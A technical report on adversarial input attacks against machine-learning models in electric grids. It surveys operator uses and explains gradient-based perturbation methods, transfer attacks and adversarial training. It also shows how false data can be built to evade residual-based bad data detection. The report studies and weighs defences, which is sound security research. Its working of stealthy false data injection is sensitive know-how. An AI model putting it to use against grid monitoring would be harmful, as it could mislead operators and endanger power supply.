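# Adversarial Input Attacks on AI Models in Energy Systems and How Robustness Is Tested

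## Where energy systems use AI models and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a few stickers can stop a classifier from recognising a road sign. In an electric grid, the inputs are mostly numbers, such as voltages, currents, breaker positions, temperatures and hourly demand. Grid operators and researchers feed these to models that predict tomorrow's demand, identify the cause of a disturbance or propose a switching action. How much harm a wrong output can do depends largely on what checks it must pass before it affects equipment, and these vary widely between uses.

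### From sensor to decision

To measure the voltage at a substation, an instrument transformer scales it down to a level that electronics can handle, and another device converts it to a number. A communication link carries the number to the control centre, where the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition, the software for real-time monitoring and control) collects it along with thousands of others. Breaker and switch status, maintenance logs, and outside data such as weather forecasts arrive by the same route, according to *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Newer sensors include phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record voltage and current many times a second against a common clock, and smart meters, which record each customer's consumption.

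The readings then pass to the energy management system, which *A.I. Analyses*, a catalogue from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), describes as the platform for grid stability, forecasting and transmission-level operations. The system routinely performs state estimation, which combines redundant, noisy readings into one consistent estimate of the grid's state. A model may take the raw readings, the estimated state, or some summary of either as input. Its output goes either to a screen for an operator to consider or directly into a control signal.

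Some models run outside the control centre. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that a meter could forecast local load or detect a fault by itself.

It matters where a false value enters, because a reading falsified at the substation must pass every check on its way to the model, while a number in the model's input is altered after those checks.

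### What operators run today

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes two forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven fairly simple models, most of them built from decision trees. A neural network designed for sequences supplies an extra forecast for some extreme weather. Staff view the results on an internal web platform.

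Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI helps utilities forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back broader deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not trace afterwards what data an AI system had taken in or why it acted as it did. Such a utility would also struggle to establish whether anyone had tampered with the input after a bad forecast.

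Disturbance classification uses fast measurements to identify the cause of a sudden swing, such as a line fault, a lost generator or routine switching. Stewart and colleagues report that many control centres already run PMU software that detects oscillations and events, but that the industry is still exploring machine learning for this task. ERCOT likewise lists a model for locating the origin of an oscillation among its potential uses.

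Stability assessment checks whether the grid would remain stable after losing a line or a generator. The conventional method is a slow simulation, but a model trained on many simulated cases can produce a result almost at once. Zhang and colleagues trace proposals of this general kind back to the 1970s. They cite iTesla, a European project that built a decision-tree toolbox for the continent's transmission system, and a similar method that researchers validated on the Entergy system in the southern United States. Neither example shows that an operator relies on such a model now, and Stewart and colleagues still present neural networks for stability assessment as proposals. ERCOT hopes that machine learning might speed up a related calculation, the search for a dispatch that respects the grid's security limits. This calculation is currently so slow that ERCOT has to restrict its real-time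 studies.

Detection of false data is at a similar stage. ERCOT lists a model that flags telemetry unusual for its source only as a possibility, but it is developing a tool to detect odd market prices. Most of these price anomalies came from erroneous data fed into the real-time dispatch calculation, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the current rule-based check. Researchers have gone further and built prototypes, including detectors for attacks on automatic generation control, the loop that adjusts generators to hold the grid's frequency.

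The clearest example of a model that controls rather than advises is at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, which must buy "control energy" whenever generation and consumption don't match. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how Swissgrid turned an advisory tool into the "Optimizer Autopilot", which predicts the coming imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Swissgrid put it into live operation between January and May 2025. Operators monitor the system and regularly check the results, but they do not approve each activation.

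Stewart and colleagues report that Entergy Louisiana's AI system, which works on smart-meter data, has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes. Their description doesn't separate predicting transformer failures, dispatching crews and automatically rerouting power, so it is hard to tell how much of the switching depends on a model. They also note that researchers have studied reinforcement-learning agents (models that learn which action to take by trial in simulation) for battery dispatch and network switching, and they list adversarial inputs among the dangers. They say the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, is also cautious. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) writes that the company is not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's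 discretion is "more important than ever". PJM does use an AI tool called HyperQ, but to review paperwork from generators that want to connect.

Operator assistants built on large language models have advanced fastest. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* introduced a pilot assistant for checking planned maintenance requests at the California Independent System Operator. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that the assistant, Genie, gives real-time recommendations to operators who vet outage requests. Genie was live by 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), from OATI, the company that built it. OATI, citing CAISO's own presentation, reports that Genie analyses more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers make the final decision.

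Most other assistants are research projects. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, examines whether a chatbot could become trustworthy enough to help control-room staff. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm-analysis tool from the same laboratory that runs on local computers. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more work of this kind through its Genesis Mission.

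So the models in daily use mostly inform people. Swissgrid's is the clearest exception, because a distorted prediction could change what power plants do before anyone checked the prediction.

### Loss, gradient, perturbation, budget

In this report, a model is a function *f* that turns an input *x* (a list of numbers) into an output *f*(*x*). The output also depends on internal numbers called parameters. A developer trains the model by adjusting the parameters to make the loss small on many inputs whose correct answers *y* are known. The loss *L* is a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. For a load forecast, it might be the squared error, so if the true demand is 50 gigawatts and the model predicts 48, the loss is 4.

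The gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one quantity increases slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input to find which readings to change slightly, and in which direction, to raise the loss fastest.

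The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows. The attacker's problem is then

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ whose size is at most ε.

Some methods instead look for the smallest δ that changes the output at all. The test designer chooses the budget, and it reflects what a real intruder could do only if the designer derived it from something physical, such as the number of meters an intruder could reach or the accuracy class of a sensor.

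The definition includes inputs made without clever mathematics. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial inputs, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Optimisation matters for testing because it finds weaknesses that crude tampering would miss.

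### Two ways to measure a change

Two common measures describe the size of a change to an input. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any one value. The L0 measure is the number of values changed, however large each change is.

Suppose a disturbance classifier takes ten voltage readings, each expressed as a fraction of its nominal value. Under an L∞ budget of 0.01, the attacker may shift every reading by up to 1% of nominal, which is 1.1 kilovolts on a 110-kilovolt line. This represents a slight bias across many sensors. Under an L0 budget of 1, the attacker may change only one reading, but to any value, which is closer to an intruder controlling a single meter.

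| Change to the ten readings | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten shift by 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| One shifts by 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

Each of these attacks fits one budget and breaks the other. A model that withstands every L∞ change of 0.01 may still fail when one meter reports nonsense, so a robustness figure means little until one knows which measure lies behind it. (A third measure, L2, takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes and falls somewhere between.)

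A small ε can also allow a large error in physical units, because developers often rescale inputs before training, for instance by dividing by the standard deviation. On a demand series with a standard deviation of 5 gigawatts, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of up to 500 megawatts in every hour.

A small perturbation budget is a poor guide to whether an attack will go unnoticed in a power system. In image research, it stands in for changes a person would not notice, but Zhang and colleagues point out that detectors also examine power system data. One of these is bad data detection, which raises an alarm when readings disagree too much with the estimated state. A tiny perturbation that violates the laws of circuits can trigger the alarm, while a much larger one that obeys them may pass.

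### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to examine the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only a final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial input.

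In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to the training data. An attacker can also train a surrogate model and craft inputs that fool it. These inputs often fool the real model too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This is less obvious for a control-room model. ERCOT's forecasts run on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot submit a thousand trial inputs as they could to a commercial cloud service. An attacker with partial knowledge of the model may be more realistic in this sector. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities often buy products with models built in, and someone who studied such a product elsewhere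 would know a good deal about the utility's copy.

An attacker's easiest aim is to cause any error, such as making a classifier label data from a line fault as anything other than "line fault". This is called an untargeted attack. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific error, such as the label "routine switching", which would lead an operator to do nothing. Forecasts have no labels, so the equivalent aim is to make the forecast too high or too low. The hardest aim is to cause a specific physical effect, such as an overloaded line, because the wrong output must also lead a person or a controller to act, and the action must have the intended result in a grid with its own protection equipment. Fooling a classifier is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could cause damage.

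### What does not count as an adversarial input

Poisoning happens before the model is in use. The attacker corrupts the training data, which makes the finished model itself defective, whereas an adversarial input leaves the model unchanged and exploits errors it already makes. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model processes, also happens while the model is in use, but it works through the meaning of the text instead of small numerical changes.

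Ordinary sensor faults are unintentional. A drifting transformer or a frozen reading can produce the same wrong output an attacker would want, and ERCOT's experience with pricing data suggests that accidental errors are common and can last for months. But faults occur more or less at random with respect to the model's weaknesses, while an attacker searches for those weaknesses, so good performance on noisy data is little evidence of good performance under attack.

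False data injection means falsifying meter readings to distort a control centre's estimate of the grid's state. It can work even if the centre uses only conventional state estimation and no AI model. If the falsified readings also feed a trained detector, and the attacker has shaped them to evade it, they are adversarial inputs as well.

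## How a small change to a signal causes misclassification

The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the model's loss the most. A fifth of a second of voltage, sampled 3,200 times a second, gives 640 numbers. Even if the attacker could only shift each number up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The gradient makes the search manageable because a single calculation gives a promising direction for shifting each number.

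Power-quality classifiers are convenient for studying how small changes to a signal cause misclassification. They take a short stretch of waveform and identify the disturbance in it, such as a sag (a brief drop in voltage), an impulse, or harmonics (distortion at multiples of the grid's frequency). Simple formulas can generate thousands of these signals, which makes experiments easy to run, but the generated signals differ noticeably from real meter recordings.

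### How small shifts add up

Suppose a linear classifier takes 200 voltage samples as input. It multiplies each sample by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the signal "normal" if the score is above zero and "disturbed" if it is below. Some weights are +0.05 and the others are −0.05, and one signal scores +0.2.

An attacker with a budget of 0.03 per sample lowers every sample that has a positive weight and raises every sample that has a negative one. Each shift takes 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 off the score. Over 200 samples this comes to 0.3, so the score falls to −0.1 and the label flips. (A shift of 0.02 per sample would have brought the score exactly to zero.)

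Now suppose that noise shifts every sample by the same 0.03, but up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0015 × √200, or about 0.02. Flipping the label would take a change more than nine times as large, which practically never happens. A developer who tested the classifier only with noise would conclude that errors of 0.03 are harmless.

The gap between the worst-case and random effects widens with more inputs, because the worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random effect only with its square root. *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024) makes the same argument about classifiers of radio signals. An attacker who controls only one sample can't add up small changes across many, and would have to shift that sample by 4 to flip the label, over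 a hundred times the shift per sample needed when the attacker controls them all.

Trained models can be less tolerant of noise than this example suggests. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, tested detectors of false data on two simulated grids. The accurate detectors had a macro-F1 (performance averaged over both classes, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.98. Random noise of a tenth of a standard deviation lowered their scores to between 0.35 and 0.91. A directed search for damaging changes within the same limit lowered every score to 0.33 or below, about what a detector would score by giving every case the same label.

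### Three ways to compute the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest. The attacker runs the model on the original signal, computes the loss against the correct label, and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each input value. The attacker then discards the size of each slope, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) gives the formula as

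*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

For the linear classifier above, this produces exactly the worst-case shift. It needs only one gradient, and *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) names speed as its main advantage. But a neural network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original signal predicts how the loss changes only near that signal, and a single large step can overshoot the region where the model fails.

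Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size, α, recomputing the gradient each time. After every step, it projects the result back into the budget. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Islam and Shihavuddin ran 20 steps, each a quarter of ε, from a random starting point. Those steps add up to five times the budget, so the search can reverse direction when the gradient changes.

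*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) calls projected gradient descent a "universal" adversary among methods that use only the gradient, meaning that a model that resists it should also resist weaker methods such as the fast gradient sign method. This is a rule of thumb. The search can get stuck, so failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that none exists.

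The Carlini–Wagner method, which takes its name from the researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, asks a different question. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*.

A label changes abruptly, so it gives the search no slope to follow. The method therefore replaces the condition with a penalty and minimises

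‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ),

where *g* is the lead that the correct class still has over its nearest rival, and is zero once that lead has gone. If the constant *c* is too small, the search saves on perturbation and leaves the label unchanged. If *c* is too large, the search succeeds with a needlessly big change. The attacker tries several values and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* describes the result as near-optimal success at a higher computational cost.

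The result is a distance for each signal, which is more informative than whether an attack succeeds within one budget. For the linear example, the L2 distance is 0.28, which corresponds to a change of 0.02 in each of the 200 samples. The formulation can also include other constraints. For example, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a smallest-change attack against a neural-network detector and allows it to alter only the sensors the attacker already controls.

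### The 2018 power-quality test

Zhang and colleagues credit *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018) with first raising the question for power systems. Chen and colleagues generated 200 signals in each of four classes (normal, sag, impulse and distortion). They trained a small neural network on 600 of the signals and tested it on the other 200, of which it labelled 97.5% correctly.

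Their attacker did not know this network and trained a surrogate model on labelled signals instead. For each test signal, the attacker computed the surrogate's gradient, kept only the entries with the largest slopes, and added those entries multiplied by ε. With ε = 0.1 and changes to 40% of the samples, the real network's accuracy fell to 67.5%. With ε = 0.03 and changes to 10% of the samples, Chen and colleagues show impulse and distortion signals that a technician would still recognise but that the network labelled normal. (They also attacked a forecast of a building's electricity use.)

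The introduction to the same paper says that the attack caused over 70% of the adversarial voltage signals to be misclassified. But an accuracy of 67.5% means that 65 of 200 signals (32.5%) were misclassified, compared with 5 before the attack. Accuracy fell further as the perturbation grew, so the 70% figure may come from a stronger attack setting, but the text doesn't identify one. The 67.5% accuracy figure is safer to quote.

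The size of the changes is also hard to determine. The fast gradient sign method moves each value by exactly ε, but Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies ε by the gradient itself, so the shift in voltage depends on how steep the loss was. The experiment established that the problem exists in this field, but it used only one small network and 200 synthetic test signals, so it gives little evidence of how serious the problem is.

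### One perturbation for each signal, or one for all

For a much larger experiment in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) generated 255,000 signals in 17 classes. Each signal had 640 samples covering ten cycles of a 50-hertz waveform. They attacked a network that labelled 98.46% of its test signals correctly.

Like the Carlini–Wagner method, the signal-specific attack looks for a small change that causes misclassification. It treats the network as linear near the signal, calculates which class boundary is nearest, and moves the signal to it. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

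The universal attack looks for a single perturbation that works on most signals. It starts from zero and goes through a sample of signals one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a signal, the attack computes the smallest addition that would push that signal over a boundary, adds it, and shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this process over the sample until the perturbation makes the model misclassify a large enough share of the signals.

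| Attack | Perturbation relative to the signal (L2) | Signals misclassified | Time per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 77% | 88% | 0.012 seconds |
| Signal-specific | 0.5% | 98% | 0.22 seconds |
| Universal | 2.6% | 74% | about 2 millionths of a second |

The first row makes the fast gradient sign method look worse than necessary, because Tian and colleagues set ε to 0.5, half the waveform's normal amplitude, to bring its success rate near that of the other attacks. Projected gradient descent would have been a closer match.

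The other two rows are more striking when compared with the noise already in the data. The simulated signals had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, so the noise was about 3% of the signal. The network classified nearly every signal correctly despite that noise, but it misclassified 98% of them after a change about a sixth as large. As in the linear example, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

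The universal perturbation took half an hour to compute, but applying it only required adding it to the signal. An attacker would not need to record a waveform, analyse it and respond before the next one arrived. However, a perturbation computed from 5,000 sample signals fooled the model on only 28% of the test set, and reaching 74% took 20,000 samples. An attacker would also have to align it with the start of the model's time window, because the perturbation's 640 values are in a fixed order.

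The attacker also could not choose the result. The model misclassified signals from all 16 other classes as "notch" (a brief, repeated dip in the waveform) more often than expected by chance, and an operator might well find a sudden increase in notches suspicious.

Forcing a specific wrong label takes a much larger change to the signal than causing any error. In *AdaptEdge*, Khan, Mynuddin and Nabil (2024) used the same 17 categories and computed universal perturbations that push signals from one class into another that the attacker chooses. Their most successful attack fooled a network on 90.78% of signals, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 decibels, which by the usual definition makes the perturbation about 70% as large as the signal. At 7 decibels, which they describe as highly imperceptible, the perturbation is still about 45% as large as the signal. Success also varied widely between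 pairs of classes, and for some pairs the attack worked on under 0.1% of signals.

### When the attacker has only a surrogate

Tian and colleagues trained surrogate models on 5% to 20% of the training data to measure how often perturbations computed on a surrogate also fool the target model. Most of the surrogates were nearly as accurate as the target.

Signal-specific perturbations rarely transferred from the surrogate to the target, which misclassified between 3.5% and 5.3% of the perturbed signals, compared with about 1.5% of clean signals. Universal perturbations caused it to misclassify 73% to 76% of signals, even when the surrogate had a different number of layers. A likely reason is that the signal-specific attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so it fails when the target's boundary is slightly different. The universal perturbation is about five times larger and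 has to work on thousands of signals, which probably favours directions that affect any model trained for the task.

*QSTAformer* (2025), which tests a model for assessing voltage stability, leaves out black-box attacks on the ground that they pose a limited threat in power systems. The signal-specific results of Tian and colleagues support that view, but their universal results contradict it, at least for attackers who can obtain similar training data.

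The best evidence from real recordings falls in between. Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, used two years of data from 40 phasor measurement units in the western United States grid, with 1,204 labelled 12-second samples of line events, generator events, oscillations and normal operation. They trained five neural networks and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner method and DeepFool, which Tian and colleagues adapted for their signal-specific attack.

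Cheng and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 86% to 100% of samples against the network they were computed for, and on 7% to 64% against a different network. The 64% rate was for two versions of the same design, and most of the other rates were below 30%. They note that attacks in image recognition often transfer between different designs at rates above 60%, and suggest that grid measurements differ too much from images for the same to happen.

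Another attack combines a surrogate with queries to the real model. At each step, it adds a direction estimated from the real model's outputs to one computed from the surrogate, and it gives the surrogate less weight as it collects more outputs. With at most 1,000 queries per sample, it succeeded on 36% to 65% of samples, while the best query-only method succeeded on 29% to 58%. The perturbations also had to keep the noise level within one decibel of its original value, which is within the normal variation of these instruments. This condition is stricter and more relevant than a small ε.

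However, the attacker in this test could alter every reading from all 40 units, spread over a very large area. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, limited how many units the attacker could alter. On a simulated 500-bus grid (a bus is a node where lines, generators or loads connect), they trained two classifiers to distinguish the loss of a generator from the loss of a large load, using data from 95 measurement units. When the attacker knew the classifier, altering two or three units was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, so almost every generator loss was labelled as a load loss and vice versa.

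The attack works partly because the classifier uses only the units with the strongest signals. The attacker first amplifies the signals from the units under attack until the classifier includes them. The limits on the changes also allowed some features of the signal to double. This is close to an L0 attack, because it makes large changes to a few sensors. The attack did considerably less damage when the attacker knew how the features were extracted but didn't know the classifier.

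One of these two classifiers was made of decision trees, whose output stays constant and then jumps at a threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Bahwal and colleagues instead used the size and direction of each jump as a rough slope. Using trees, as ERCOT's main forecasting models do, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of attack, although the trees resisted the attacker with partial knowledge better than the simpler linear classifier did.

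A low transfer rate can also be misleading, because it may result from a badly fitted model. Islam and Shihavuddin tested transfer between an ordinary neural network and a simulated quantum classifier, using testbed recordings labelled "attack" or "natural". At first, perturbations computed on the neural network did 4.6 times as much damage to the quantum classifier as perturbations computed on the quantum classifier did to the neural network. The gap arose because they had fitted the neural network badly. It labelled 96.6% of cases as attacks, which left few predictions for a perturbation to change. Once they corrected the fit, the ratio fell to 0.9.

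Some robustness studies of fault classifiers test the effect of missing measurements, rather than measurements chosen to mislead the model. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) is one example, and its results help an engineer decide which channels need backup.

### Training a model on adversarial inputs

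Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The developer takes a batch of training signals, computes adversarial versions of them against the current model, and keeps the original correct labels. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these altered signals, often together with the clean ones. Because the model has now changed, its weak points have moved, so the developer computes fresh adversarial inputs for the next batch. In mathematical terms, training now looks for the parameters that

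minimise the average, over the training data, of max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ whose size is at most ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described at the start of this section. Solving it again for every batch makes training slow. Ten attack steps per batch require ten extra gradient calculations before each adjustment.

Tian and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, generating signal-specific adversarial inputs only once, against the original network. They then trained the network for ten more passes through a mixture of these inputs and clean signals. Accuracy on adversarial test signals rose from 2% to about 93%, while accuracy on clean signals fell from 98.5% to about 83%.

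The gain from retraining is probably smaller than it looks, because Tian and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained network on adversarial signals computed against the old one, and an attacker would compute new ones. They separately measured how large a perturbation the signal-specific attack needed, and report that this robustness improved by 200% after three passes. If that means the required perturbation tripled, it rose from 0.5% to about 1.5% of the signal, which is still less than the noise in the data.

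The loss of accuracy on clean signals, by contrast, affects the model every day. At these accuracies, the retrained network would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one signal in seven were adversarial. A utility might still accept the lower accuracy on clean signals if one missed attack could do far more harm than many false labels, but retraining doesn't seem worthwhile for routine power-quality monitoring.

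Training an image model to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on clean images, and research has reduced this loss without removing it. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) includes a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A leading method reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 50.7% under a strong combination of attacks. Training the same method with a larger perturbation budget raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.2.

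In the worst case, training can make a model stable but useless. Islam and Shihavuddin trained two detectors on their testbed data with fresh adversarial inputs in every batch. This raised the quantum classifier's macro-F1 under attack by 0.34, well above the threshold they had set in advance. But on clean data, in at least eight of ten training runs, both detectors scored about the same as a model that labels every case an attack. No perturbation can change the output of such a model, because it always gives the same answer. Both detectors were weak to begin with, so this result may not apply to accurate ones, but it shows why robustness scores should be reported together with clean accuracy.

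Training a network to resist one attack may not protect it against others. Tian and colleagues found that their network could become easier to fool with the signal-specific attack after training on signals from the fast gradient sign method, which makes much larger perturbations. Training on a stronger attack should help against weaker ones of the same type, as *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* argues for projected gradient descent, but only if their perturbations stay within the limit used in training.

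## How grid physics limits attacks on models that detect false data

An attacker can alter each sample of a recorded waveform independently, but has much less freedom with readings from across a grid, because they all describe the same circuit. If a false reading puts 80 megawatts on a line, the readings at both ends of the line and at the neighbouring buses have to be consistent with it. Control centres check this consistency with a calculation that doesn't use a trained model, so an attacker has to get past that check as well as any model that examines the data.

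### From readings to residual

State estimation starts from the equation

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities that make up the grid's state, and *e* is the list of measurement errors. In the simplified "DC" model of power flow, the unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses. The power on a line is the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). The matrix *H* therefore contains the grid's wiring plan and the reactance of every line.

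There are more readings than unknowns. For example, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, uses a standard test grid with 14 buses, which has 54 readings for 13 unknown angles. (The angle at the remaining bus serves as the reference.) The estimator computes the state that fits all the readings best, in the least-squares sense:

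*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*.

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those the best-fitting state would produce. Bad data detection raises an alarm when the residual's size exceeds a threshold τ, which the operator sets high enough that ordinary noise rarely triggers an alarm. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) describes a common variant, the largest normalised residual test. This test divides each meter's residual by the spread expected from noise and compares the largest result with a threshold, which also helps to identify the faulty meter.

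Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same voltage. That voltage is the only unknown, so *H* is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. If someone adds 0.1 to one reading, the average rises by 0.033. The change moves that reading 0.067 above the new estimate and the other two 0.033 below it, which adds a component of size √(0.067² + 0.033² + 0.033²), or 0.082, to the residual. With typical meter errors of 0.01, noise alone would give a residual of about 0.014, so the alarm would almost certainly sound.

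If the attacker adds 0.1 to all three meter readings, the estimate rises by the full 0.1 and the residual doesn't change. The attack has three times the effect and doesn't trigger the alarm.

### Why the alarm misses false data of the form *Hc*

The same thing happens in a grid of any size. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by some list of errors *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. The estimator then computes

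(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ cancels *H*ᵀ*WH*. The new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the old one. The false readings are exactly what honest meters would have reported if the grid had been in the state *x̂* + *c*, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Real power flow is nonlinear, so a function *h*(*x*) replaces *Hx*. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), the equivalent false data is *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*). The attacker then also needs to know the current state, or a good approximation of it.

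*Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traces the result to a 2009 paper by Liu, Ning and Reiter, which also proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than *m* − *n* meters can always find false data of this form. In the three-meter example, *m* − *n* is two, so the attacker needs all three. On the 118-bus grid that Li and colleagues simulated, with 186 readings, the guarantee requires about 70 meters. Fewer can be enough if the attacker chooses them well, because shifting the angle at one bus only affects readings near that bus. Either way, the attacker has to coordinate the changes. For example, *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) explains that someone who wants to hide excessive power consumption must falsify generation and line-flow readings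 to match.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) simulates this kind of attack over time on the 14-bus grid, with *c* set to 0.1 for every state variable. The readings shifted noticeably but kept rising and falling in the same pattern as before. The estimated states moved roughly in parallel with the true ones.

Operators can defend against such attacks by protecting selected meters with tamper-proof hardware or by verifying part of the state with phasor measurement units. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor point out that both are expensive. Learned detectors became popular because they need only software in the control centre. They compare readings with the patterns of normal operation rather than checking whether the readings agree with each other, since a state can satisfy every circuit law and still involve a combination of demands that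 rarely occurs. The detector that Li and colleagues trained was 98.9% accurate on simulated data and detected 98.6% of the false data that the residual test could not detect.

These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, because both the normal readings and the attacks came from simulation. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, for instance, set each bus's demand at random between 80% and 120% of its base value. They expect real demand profiles to give similar results, but they didn't test this.

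### Why perturbations from image research trip the alarm

In *adversarial false data injection*, the attacker starts with false data of the form *Hc* and adds a perturbation δ to hide it from a trained detector. The perturbation must not set off the residual alarm that *Hc* was designed to avoid.

The fast gradient sign method does not account for this requirement and moves every reading by the full budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the gradient's signs for the three meters are plus, minus and plus. The estimate moves by 0.033, the same as when one meter changed, but the residual component doubles to 0.163.

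Any perturbation splits into a part of the form *Hc*, which shifts the state estimate without changing the residual, and a remainder that goes into the residual. If the perturbation's direction is random and the meters are equally accurate, the remainder averages 1 − *n*/*m* of the perturbation's squared size, or 76% on the 14-bus grid. A gradient step isn't random, but nothing constrains it to the form *Hc* either. Image classifiers have no comparable check, since any grid of pixel values is a valid image.

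*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, August 2026), prepared for a task force of the IEEE Power and Energy Society, compares how well the fast gradient sign method works against an image classifier and against a detector of false data. As the perturbation grows, the attack's success rate against the image classifier climbs quickly, while the structure of the picture barely changes. Against the detector, the success rate stays low while the residual rises steadily, and the residual crosses the alarm threshold before the attack becomes effective.

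A larger experiment, reported in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms this. It tested eight kinds of attack on a simulated 300-bus grid against ten trained detectors and several residual tests. One attack used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, computed on a surrogate detector. It evaded the trained detectors 57% of the time, so attacks computed on one model can often fool others. But the largest normalised residual test missed only about a third of these attacks on average across four levels of access to the sensors.

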